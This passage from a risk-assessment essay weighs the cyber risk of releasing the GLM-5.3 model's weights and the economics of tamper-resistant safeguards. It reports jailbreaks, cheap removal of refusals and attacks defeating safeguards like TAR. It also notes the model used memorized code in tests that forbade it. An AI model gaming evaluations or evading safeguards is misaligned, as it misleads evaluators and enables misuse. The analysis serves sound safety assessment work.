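### Two ways the tests could mislead

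The Japanese institute nearly reported the opposite result. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. After the institute changed three settings that control how the test passes a model's earlier reasoning back to it, GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

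An assessor who stopped after the first run would have concluded that the release added no risk. That run understated GLM-5.3's ability by at least 7.7 points, compared with 0.6 points for GLM-5.2. The institute similarly warned that failing to find an ability in an open-weight model does not prove that the ability is absent, because attackers can choose their own tools and settings.

Irregular found a problem that works in the other direction. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company also asked the model to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code memorized from training, which no rule forbade. In separate tests that did forbid it, the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

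Remembering the original code makes a planted flaw easier to spot, so these tests may overstate how well the model finds unknown flaws. The Japanese institute has the same reservation about ExploitBench, since the model may have seen published analyses of the V8 flaws. Irregular observed such behaviour in closed models too, so comparisons between models may still be roughly right even if every score is too high.

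Hands-on work gives better evidence about unknown flaws. An Anthropic researcher spent under an hour supervising GLM-5.3 while it searched a widely used browser for flaws over the course of a day. It discovered several that were previously unknown and combined them into a web page that can read files on the computer of anyone who visits it. Epoch AI achieved something similar with Firefox. Memory can't fully explain these results, but experts ran the sessions, so they don't measure how much more a novice could do with the model than without it.

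### Who gains from the conclusions

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people read its report. Vonk points out that the company doesn't publish its own weights, that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and that Anthropic ends the report by asking governments to test the model's successors. In July, Lawfare repeated a claim from a single unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

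Anthropic's interest is a weak reason to doubt the measurements. Z.AI reported about 8.7 points on ExploitBench for its own model, CAISI about 9.8 and the Japanese institute 8.34, so parties with very different interests roughly agree on how capable the model is. CAISI's figure is higher partly because it kept the best of three attempts. Anthropic's interest matters more in the interpretation. For example, its report does not mention the two-week delay, and "without meaningful safeguards" is a judgement about how much refusals should count when people can remove them.

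### The model as released

GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, according to Vonk's account of Anthropic's tests. But when Irregular tested the official version, with no safeguards removed, the model did not refuse any of the 13 attack scenarios. An assessor who counted refusals in the first result alone would have found the model fairly safe.

The likely explanation is that a simulated attack resembles the authorised testing that security professionals routinely do, which Z.AI had designed the safeguards to allow. An attacker's request can look the same. Even an assessor who insists on testing the released version should therefore report a high level of dangerous hacking ability, provided the test includes realistic tasks as well as openly criminal requests.

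Anthropic also tried three ways of getting past the refusals in simulated situations where the model should have declined. They worked in 64%, 92% and 100% of trials. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because Claude customers can try only the 64% method. The other two need more control than Anthropic's API gives.

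Still, 64% is a high success rate for the easiest of the three. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.36²). The refusals would stop someone who asks bluntly and gives up, but few people attempt a serious network attack on impulse.

### With the safeguards removed

Anthropic itself modified GLM-5.3's weights to remove its refusals, using about 2,200 GPU hours, which cost roughly $4,400. It estimates that an experienced team would need only 600 hours, or about $1,200. After Anthropic's changes, the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions. But science questions are a poor test of hacking ability, which the changes may have reduced.

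Other people did not need such a budget, because altered copies appeared online within days of the release. This was predictable, since NIST (2026) had noted in its July assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist prompts well.

GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop and needs data-centre hardware. Many would-be attackers don't own such hardware, but they can rent it or pay someone else to run the model. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) discusses companies that already sell access to altered open models through an API. The model is also cheap to use once it is running. The Japanese institute estimated that all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679 at normal prices, or about $17 each.

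The released model already attempts most hacking tasks, so removing its safeguards changes the risk estimate less than it would for biological weapons. With the altered copy, an attacker mainly avoids the occasional refusal in the middle of a long job. For this release, the estimate depends more on the comparison baseline than on which version is tested.

### Compared with earlier open models

GLM-5.3 added a lot to what people could already download. On the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.2 never reached the top tier of control over the program, while GLM-5.3 reached it on eight of 41 tasks. If the two models were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 190 times. Anthropic's second test is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If each model tried each of the 100 tasks once, a result of four against none would happen by chance about once in eight times.

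CAISI had found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, so it was not an unusually weak rival. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that another large open model, Kimi K3, reached the most severe outcome on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20. The 2024 framework's conclusion that open models added little risk in vulnerability detection clearly no longer applies.

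GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a sufficiently skilled team might have trained GLM-5.2 to hack about as well as GLM-5.3 does. Under the like-for-like rule, an assessor worried about such a team should compare GLM-5.3 with the strongest fine-tuned version of GLM-5.2, and the difference could then be small. A state programme might manage that training, but the release gave ordinary criminal groups a level of hacking ability that they could not have trained into GLM-5.2 themselves.

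GLM-5.2 therefore deserved closer scrutiny in June. The gpt-oss study found that extra training barely improved hacking ability, while Z.AI's training more than doubled its model's score. The security researcher Saxe had already argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could use open models of that generation to find unknown flaws and, after fine-tuning, to run long scams with little supervision. If he was right, some of the risk that people now attribute to GLM-5.3 was already present in the baseline.

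GLM-5.3's advantage over other open models may also have been short. The developer of a newer open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, promised to release its weights by 4 November, about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's. If the newer model is as good at hacking, GLM-5.3 brought the capability forward by only about ten weeks, though those weeks may have been the most harmful because software companies had not yet fixed the flaws the model can find.

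### Compared with closed models

Mythos Preview should not count as part of the baseline, because Anthropic had given it only to trusted defenders and a criminal could not have used it instead of GLM-5.3. Counting it would make GLM-5.3 appear to add almost nothing, since GLM-5.3 did slightly worse on both of Anthropic's tests. The comparison is good evidence of GLM-5.3's capability, but not of its marginal risk.

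CAISI's four-month lag has the same limitation. CAISI and Anthropic both tested the US models with their safeguards switched off, which is right for comparing abilities. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits. For someone seeking to misuse a model, the real alternative to GLM-5.3 was a less capable or more closely guarded one. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 5.22 points on the Japanese institute's tests and reached the top tier only once.

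Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. He uses this to argue that closed models should be widely available to defenders. But if he is right, closed models are also poor substitutes for an open one for attackers, which raises the marginal risk of publishing weights.

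Z.AI could also have kept GLM-5.3 on its own service after the two weeks. Compared with that, publication added much of the risk, at least for attackers who plan ahead. The amount depends on how well the hosted safeguards would have worked, which the published tests of the downloaded model cannot measure.

### Compared with a fixed limit

The four assessments can show whether GLM-5.3 crosses a capability threshold, but not whether it crosses a limit on total risk, because none of them estimated harm in deaths, dollars or successful attacks. Anthropic implied a capability threshold in April when it judged that a model able to build complete exploits on its own was too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 performs at about the level that led to that decision.

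The weakness of this argument is that it depends on Anthropic's judgement of where the line should be. If Anthropic was too cautious in April, a model can reach the same level and still be acceptable.

Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, GLM-5.3 would fall into the middle tier because it was better at hacking than every other open model but worse than the leading closed ones. It would have needed a red-line analysis. Z.AI's two-week delay was a kind of staged release, but it does not replace that analysis.

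Comparing GLM-5.3 with a baseline without any AI gives the highest estimate of marginal risk, because that estimate includes what GLM-5.2 could already do. GLM-5.3 scores 8.34 points on ExploitBench, which is only a rough proxy for harm, and 3.37 of those points were available before the release.

### What defenders gained

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders can also use GLM-5.3. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview, helped trusted partners find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.AI argues that such tools should also reach open-source developers and small security teams. eWeek mentions a Z.AI ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects.

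Saxe gives reasons to expect defenders to gain more than attackers from wide access. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before anyone else sees it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so a better tool changes less for them. He concedes that attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing safety training and adding specialist training.

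The benefit, like the risk, should be measured against what people can already use. A large company that already uses a hosted model for security work gains little from another model of similar ability, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used library and can't get into a restricted programme may gain a lot. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it, whereas an attacker can use a working exploit at once.

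Time to fix flaws is therefore part of the benefit. Glasswing's partners had nearly five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, while Z.AI's partners had two weeks. Each flaw that Glasswing's partners fixed is one fewer for GLM-5.3's users to exploit, so restricting access to Mythos Preview may have made the open release of GLM-5.3 less harmful.

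### Lambert's reply and the missing attacks

On 6 October, a week after Anthropic's report, Lambert published "The cyber risk discourse is broken", whose central passage he reprints in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an accidental release of Mythos Preview would have caused a clear increase in security incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump in risk.

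He was answering predictions of catastrophe. In April, for instance, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". A quiet month is fairly good evidence against that prediction. If attackers had disabled power grids or payment systems, everyone would have noticed, even if nobody could tell which model they had used.

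A quiet month is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in successful attacks. Victims may take months to discover a break-in. The traces left behind show what the attacker's code did, but seldom which model wrote it. When people run their own copy of GLM-5.3, no provider has a record of their prompts.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that the release is seriously harmful. If it is, there is a 20% chance that someone publicly links a major attack to it within a month. If it isn't, the chance is 2%. After a month without such a report, the observer's confidence should fall only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.98), or 45%. Now suppose the feared harm is so large that the 20% chance becomes 70%. A month without a report then reduces confidence to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.98), or 23%.

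Lambert and Anthropic disagree less than their tone suggests. Anthropic claims that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, and the tests support this. Lambert claims that greater capability had not yet led to disaster. He accepts that there would be more attacks, which is a marginal risk by any definition, but in saying "fine" he doesn't specify how many more would be too many.

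Lambert became less comfortable within weeks. By 30 October, people were using the name "Black October" for a run of disclosures of critical flaws, including one called PHP2Shell, and reported hacks had increased. Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post but was nervous about it, and that he was no cybersecurity expert. He still expected people to cope, though he said "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also noted that Epoch AI's Firefox exploit works only if an attacker sets up a malicious website and gets people to visit it.

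None of this shows how much GLM-5.3 contributed. In his account of the October events, Lambert does not attribute PHP2Shell or the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to the model, and he considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator because it has a long history of hacks. At the end of November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed more than a dozen recent breaches, outages and newly disclosed flaws. The list includes victims and flaws but not the AI models that attackers used, and at least one entry, a halt to US flights, resulted from a router upgrade.

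The Japanese institute offers more direct evidence about open models, citing reports of attackers who installed them on hijacked cloud computers. 日本時事新聞 does not name the models. A rise in disclosures is also ambiguous evidence, because disclosures increase when either defenders or attackers find more flaws.

A better test would compare how quickly criminals began to exploit the kinds of software flaws that GLM-5.3 exploits well and the kinds it handles badly, before and after the weights came out at the end of August. If exploitation of the first kind sped up much more than exploitation of the second, the release would be a likely cause, even if no attacker had been caught using the model. The comparison would be cleanest for September and October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due.

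## How durable safeguards would change the assessment

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic about $4,400. When removal is this cheap, an assessor should assume that misusers will have an altered copy. If removal cost $10 million, hardly anyone would run an altered copy, and the released version could be the right one to test. The price at which that becomes true depends on how much misusers can pay and what else they could use.

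### The cheapest route to a capability

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can remove the new model's safeguards, download an altered copy of an older open model, get past a closed model's safeguards, or do without AI. Suppose they take the cheapest route that gives them the help they want, and give up if every route costs too much. Let C be the cost of removing the new model's safeguards, K the cost of the cheapest other route to equally useful help, and b the most that a particular misuser would pay. The release then enables new misuse only by people for whom:

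C ≤ b < K

People who wouldn't pay what it costs to remove the new model's safeguards can only use it as released. People who would pay for the next-best alternative could already get equally useful help, so the harm they do belongs in the baseline. An assessor can therefore test the model as released if removing the safeguards costs more than any misuser would pay, or more than that alternative.

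Suppose jailbreaking a closed model for a long fraud takes $3,000 worth of time, and removing the new open model's safeguards costs $500. The release enables fraudsters who would pay at least $500 but less than $3,000. If removal instead costs $4,000, the release enables nobody, because anyone who could afford it could jailbreak the closed model for less.

The other route often gives less useful help. A misuser who can download an older model for free, with its safeguards already removed, will pay no more to remove the new model's safeguard than the new model's advantage is worth to them. If that advantage is worth $100, they won't spend $150 on removing the safeguard, however rich they are.

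Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use a similar model for hosted AI assistants, with costs measured in time. Experts estimate how long misusers would be willing to spend on an attack. A red team, made up of people paid to get round the safeguards, then measures how much time the safeguards add. If a misuser could make Q useful requests a day without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then:

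time needed = r/Q + E(r)

On a hosted model, E(r) usually grows with the number of requests, because the provider can block each new one, fix known jailbreaks and close accounts. Removing an open model's safeguards takes the same effort whether the user makes ten requests or ten thousand. For someone who downloads a copy that another person has altered, E(r) is close to zero from the start.

### A thousand misusers and one shared copy

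In the opening example, existing altered models led to 109 units of harm a year, and a new model with its safeguards removed raised this to 112. Suppose that 1,000 would-be misusers account equally for the 3 added units, so each one who gets an altered copy of the new model adds 0.003. Of these people, 900 would pay up to $100 for it, 90 up to $2,000, nine up to $30,000 and one up to $1 million. (Clymer and colleagues define a novice as having less than $30,000 available.)

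| Removal cost | Misusers who would pay | Added harm without sharing | Added harm if someone who pays publishes a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| $1,200 | 100 | 0.3 | 3 |
| $20,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 3 |
| $500,000 | 1 | 0.003 | 3 |
| $2 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without sharing, even a modest safeguard prevents most of the harm. Raising the removal cost from $50 to $1,200 stops 900 people, which avoids 2.7 of the 3 units of harm.

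Once somebody publishes an altered copy, all 1,000 can use it and the full 3 units return. To prevent this, the removal cost has to exceed the most that anyone willing to share would pay. If the person with $1 million works for a secret state programme and would never share, a removal cost just above $30,000 protects against the other 999. If that person would share, the cost has to exceed $1 million.

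Someone is likely to share a modified copy even if most people keep theirs private. If ten people can afford to remove the safeguards and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing the result, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A fraudster could download a copy published by someone who merely finds refusals annoying, so an assessor has to consider the budgets of hobbyists and companies as well as those of misusers.

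If people can sell access to a model with its safeguards removed, removal has to cost even more to deter misuse. A seller who charges $2,000 for access could collect $200,000 from the 100 people in the example who would pay that much. A removal cost of $150,000 would be too much for 999 of the misusers acting alone, but a business that sells to them could still cover it. Lambert noted that such businesses already exist.

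### How much harm is left to prevent

A durable safeguard can prevent only the harm that its removal would add, which in the example is 112 − 109 = 3 units. It does not reduce the harm from older altered models. If the new model were the only AI available, the same safeguard would prevent 112 − 102 = 10 units.

The limit on how much harm a durable safeguard can prevent is higher for a model that is far ahead of the others. If the altered version of a new model would raise harm to 130 units, a durable safeguard could prevent 21 of them. Durable safeguards are therefore most valuable on models with a large lead, which are also the ones people are most tempted to alter.

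The benefit of a durable safeguard lasts only until somebody publishes an equally capable model without one. A model with a three-month lead therefore needs a safeguard that resists removal for three months.

Durable safeguards could prevent much more harm if all developers used them. In the earlier series of ten releases, yearly harm reached 127.6 units after the fifth and 162.9 after the tenth. If the last five models all had durable safeguards, yearly harm would stay near 127.6 units. But one developer could undo this by publishing an unprotected equivalent of the tenth model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* raises this problem and the question of what would make developers worldwide adopt such a safeguard.

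### The six steps with a durable safeguard

Suppose a developer applies the 2024 framework to a new open model whose safeguard costs $500,000 to remove. Only one person who wants to misuse the model would pay that much, and that person won't share or sell the modified model.

| Step | If removal is cheap | If removal costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Anyone who can download and run an altered copy | The one misuser who can pay, and anyone who gets past the safeguard without removing it |
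| Existing risk without open models | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Existing defences without open models | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Marginal risk over existing open models | 3 units | About 0.003 units, plus any harm from the model as released |
| Ease of defence | The safeguard barely counts | The safeguard counts, but the developer can't repair it |
| Uncertainty | How fast models improve and attackers adopt them | The same, plus the true removal cost and how fast it falls |

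When safeguards are durable, an attacker's resources matter much more at the first step than when they are easy to remove. The assessor also has to describe people who might share a copy with the safeguards removed, a group the framework doesn't mention.

Durable safeguards would change the estimate of marginal risk more than any other part of the assessment. The released version would become the right one to test for nearly all users. Testers would still need far more attempts than a provider would allow, because nobody limits how many prompts a person can try when running the model at home.

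Durable safeguards would affect Kapoor and colleagues' two cases differently. They would hardly change the finding of considerable risk from sexual images of real people, because abusers could keep using altered versions of Stable Diffusion. A durable safeguard on a new image model would prevent only the additional harm from its better images.

Attackers and defenders make much the same requests when looking for software flaws, so a durable safeguard would have to limit the model's ability to find them. That would lower the risk from a model like GLM-5.3 but also remove much of its value to defenders. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether data filtering can limit abilities, such as hacking, that are closely tied to beneficial ones.

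Even with a durable safeguard, the developer can't monitor a downloaded model or take it back. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens to a hosted model when somebody finds a jailbreak that works on any request. In their example, the risk takes about three months to exceed the acceptable level, and the developer has committed to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month. The developer of an open model could do neither. A safeguard against biological misuse also wouldn't help if the model turned out to be dangerous in some other way.

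Durable safeguards may deprive legitimate users of some benefits of customisation. If restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses costs an attacker $500,000, a vaccine laboratory that needs the same knowledge may have to spend about as much. Developers could instead host a version that retains this knowledge on their computers for vetted users. Thinking Machines Lab describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage between ordinary API access and open weights, because customers can adapt the model while the provider monitors use and can withdraw access. But hosting would do little for a laboratory that can't send its data to a provider.

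### Safeguards that failed wider tests

Researchers have reported durable safeguards before, but other teams have often defeated them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that trains a model to withstand simulated attempts to undo its safeguards. The paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, each a small update of the weights. In the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) claimed resistance to hundreds of steps.

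Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and another safeguard, RepNoise. Small changes to the original tests defeated both, and in some cases repeating a test with different random choices was enough. Training the TAR model on data unrelated to weapons largely restored the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove, which suggests that TAR had never removed it.

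TAR also damaged the model. Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a common programming test. It also complied with more harmful requests outside the field TAR was meant to protect. Such a model would be of little interest to legitimate users, and perhaps to misusers as well.

More recent safeguards have also done badly. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with safeguards meant to resist tampering. They counted an attack as successful only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

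Without the restriction on lost ability, some models looked very harmful because they complied with everything, although they had lost much of the competence that would make their answers useful. An assessor who ignored this loss would underestimate how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard without ruining the model.

Some safeguards resist fine-tuning but fail against easier changes. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, report that harmful requests to protected models succeeded less than 10% of the time at first and 16% to 96% of the time after attacks that involved no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also found large increases in harmful answers from protected models after easy changes.

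An attacker will choose the cheapest method that works, so:

removal cost = the lowest cost of any successful method

If a safeguard raises the cost of removing it by fine-tuning from $200 to $20,000, but another removal method costs $5, an attacker can still remove it for $5. A developer who reports only resistance to fine-tuning could overstate the minimum cost of removal by a factor of 4,000.

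### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The cheap methods that defeat refusals get a model to use knowledge it already has, so they should achieve less if the model never learned the dangerous material. In November 2025, the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* called risk reduction techniques for open-weight models immature overall, but described filtering training data as more robust than trying to remove knowledge later.

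The main evidence is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter used only a list of terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A second version used a small language model to review some of the documents the list flagged and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

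The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of scientific text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the comparison safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid the comparison safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Filtering therefore protects against ordinary users accidentally removing the safeguard, which is useful even if a determined attacker can still succeed.

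By contrast, OpenAI's partial filtering of gpt-oss's training data made no detectable difference to the model's biology scores, so how thoroughly the data is filtered probably matters a great deal.

Even the 10,000-step attacks took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, at a computing cost of around $200 according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. Of the 1,000 misusers in the table, 100 could afford that without help.

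Suitable data may be a bigger expense. O'Brien and colleagues took their fine-tuning material from a set of data and tests that they cite as costing more than $200,000 to create. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect good data. Their material was a fairly harmless stand-in for information about weapons, which could be harder to assemble. But a good dataset can be shared, just as altered models can, and later attackers would then pay only for computing.

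Filtering also has limits that greater resistance to fine-tuning would not fix. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models used it well. Adding another safeguard made it harder for the models to use such passages, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages at once. They note that someone who can find the right documents could also read them without the model, so the uplift may be small. That argument is weaker for a novice, who may need the model to explain the documents.

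O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not from developing general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering might make a model worse at advising on pathogens, but it would do little to stop someone from using the model to write scam emails.

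More capable models may also use general reasoning to work out knowledge that the developer filtered from their training data. Thinking Machines Lab considers this an open question. A test of a 6.9-billion-parameter model provides little evidence either way, because such a model reasons much worse than current ones.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that complete filtering of the training data ensures a model has learned nothing from the excluded documents, but doesn't determine how quickly it could learn the subject later. In some of the paper's experiments, rearranging part of a model's weights slowed fine-tuning without changing the model's answers or excluding more data. So if an attack needs many fine-tuning steps, this is evidence about that attack on that particular model, and doesn't prove that the missing knowledge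 is hard to restore.

### Larger models and falling prices

The $200 figure is for a small model, and removal should cost more for a larger one. The forum post uses a simple formula in which C₀ is the removal cost for a model with N₀ parameters, C the removal cost for a model with N parameters, and k how steeply the cost rises with size:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

If k is 1, the cost of removing a safeguard rises in proportion to the model's size. A safeguard that costs $200 to remove from a 7-billion-parameter model would then cost $20,000 to remove from one with 700 billion parameters, about the size of GLM-5.3. That is roughly five times what Anthropic spent on removing GLM-5.3's refusals. A cost that high would stop most individuals but few organised groups.

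The post was written without published measurements of k. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models, and restoring that performance also took more resources.

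Evidence from language models is also encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an otherwise harmless document with one dangerous passage can stay in the training data. According to *DETER* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, Rathi and Radford found that this filtering works better as models grow and tolerates some labelling errors. These results make it more plausible that filtering will work in large models, but a result at 3 billion parameters may not hold at 700 billion.

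Removal will also get cheaper after the release. The forum post cites estimates from Epoch AI that computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year and that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these trends make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. For removal to still cost more than $10,000 after three years, it would have to cost $10,000 × 1.4³, or about $27,000, today if only hardware improves. At the combined rate, it would have to cost $10,000 × 4.2³, or about $740,000.

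If the cost is $200 at 7 billion parameters, a 700-billion-parameter model needs a k of about 1.07 to meet the lower target and about 1.8 to meet the higher one. The lower target may be within reach, but the higher one requires the cost to rise almost with the square of the model's size.

The higher target is probably too pessimistic about removal itself, because better training methods make it cheaper to build a new model but don't automatically make it cheaper to alter weights that are already public. However, a new attack could make removal cheaper overnight, so the cost may fall in sudden drops instead of steadily. AI agents that can do machine-learning work also reduce the skill an attacker needs.

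The combined rate matters more for the maximum protection a safeguard can give, because nobody will pay more to alter a model than to train an equivalent one from scratch. The post estimates that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, cost about $10 million to train. If that cost falls 4.2-fold a year, the combined rate, training an equivalent would cost about $32,000 four years later. Even a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would then give little protection against a group with that much money, unless the group lacked the necessary data or skill.

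### Reporting a safeguard that might fail

An assessor can't measure the cost of removing a safeguard exactly, because somebody may always find a cheaper method. A successful $60,000 attack shows that removal costs at most that much, but a failed one doesn't show that it costs more. The assessor should therefore report a range, along with the attacks that testers tried, what they spent and what the model could do afterwards.

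Qi and colleagues compare evaluating the durability of safeguards to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar statement about a model would specify the testers' skill, budget, time, data and methods.

A report on an invented model might contain results like these, with the cost of data included:

| Changes tried | Testers' total cost | Dangerous ability restored? |
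|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | $500 | No |
| Changes to the model without training | $2,000 | No |
| Fine-tuning | $60,000 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, with relevant documents supplied | $15,000 | Yes |

The known upper limit on the removal cost is $15,000, not $60,000. In the example with 1,000 misusers, ten would pay that much, and any of them might publish the altered copy. The assessor should still report 3 added units and treat the safeguard as a delay.

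*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing at several levels, from prompts to changes in the weights, before a release. The report should also give the result of the most successful attack, not just an average. TAR's developers tested 28 attacks and reported the average result. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of these were variations of the same method on the same data, while the two attacks that reliably defeated TAR accounted for only a fourteenth of the weight in the average. Hossain and colleagues give both figures for each model, since the average still indicates how much searching an attacker would have to do.

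Assessors also need a common definition of when a safeguard has been removed. *DETER* measures how much fine-tuning on the dangerous subject a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one, using an attack the researchers have tuned to work well. If developers used the same end point, readers could compare the costs of removing different safeguards. Intermediate results are useful too, because a safeguard that loses only half its effect when an attacker spends $15,000 might still prevent some harm.

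Suppose instead that every attack failed, including several that cost $60,000. The assessor might estimate a 40% chance that removal will become cheap enough for someone to publish an altered copy soon after release. The expected added harm is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units a year. The report should give all three figures: close to 0 if the safeguard holds, 3 if it fails, and 1.2 on average.

A developer willing to accept 2 added units would publish the model if it used the average figure, but not if it used the figure for failure. The average is a reasonable guide for harms such as fraud, where the damage builds up gradually and defenders can adapt. For a harm that could kill many people at once, the developer should plan for failure, because nobody can repair the safeguard on copies already downloaded.
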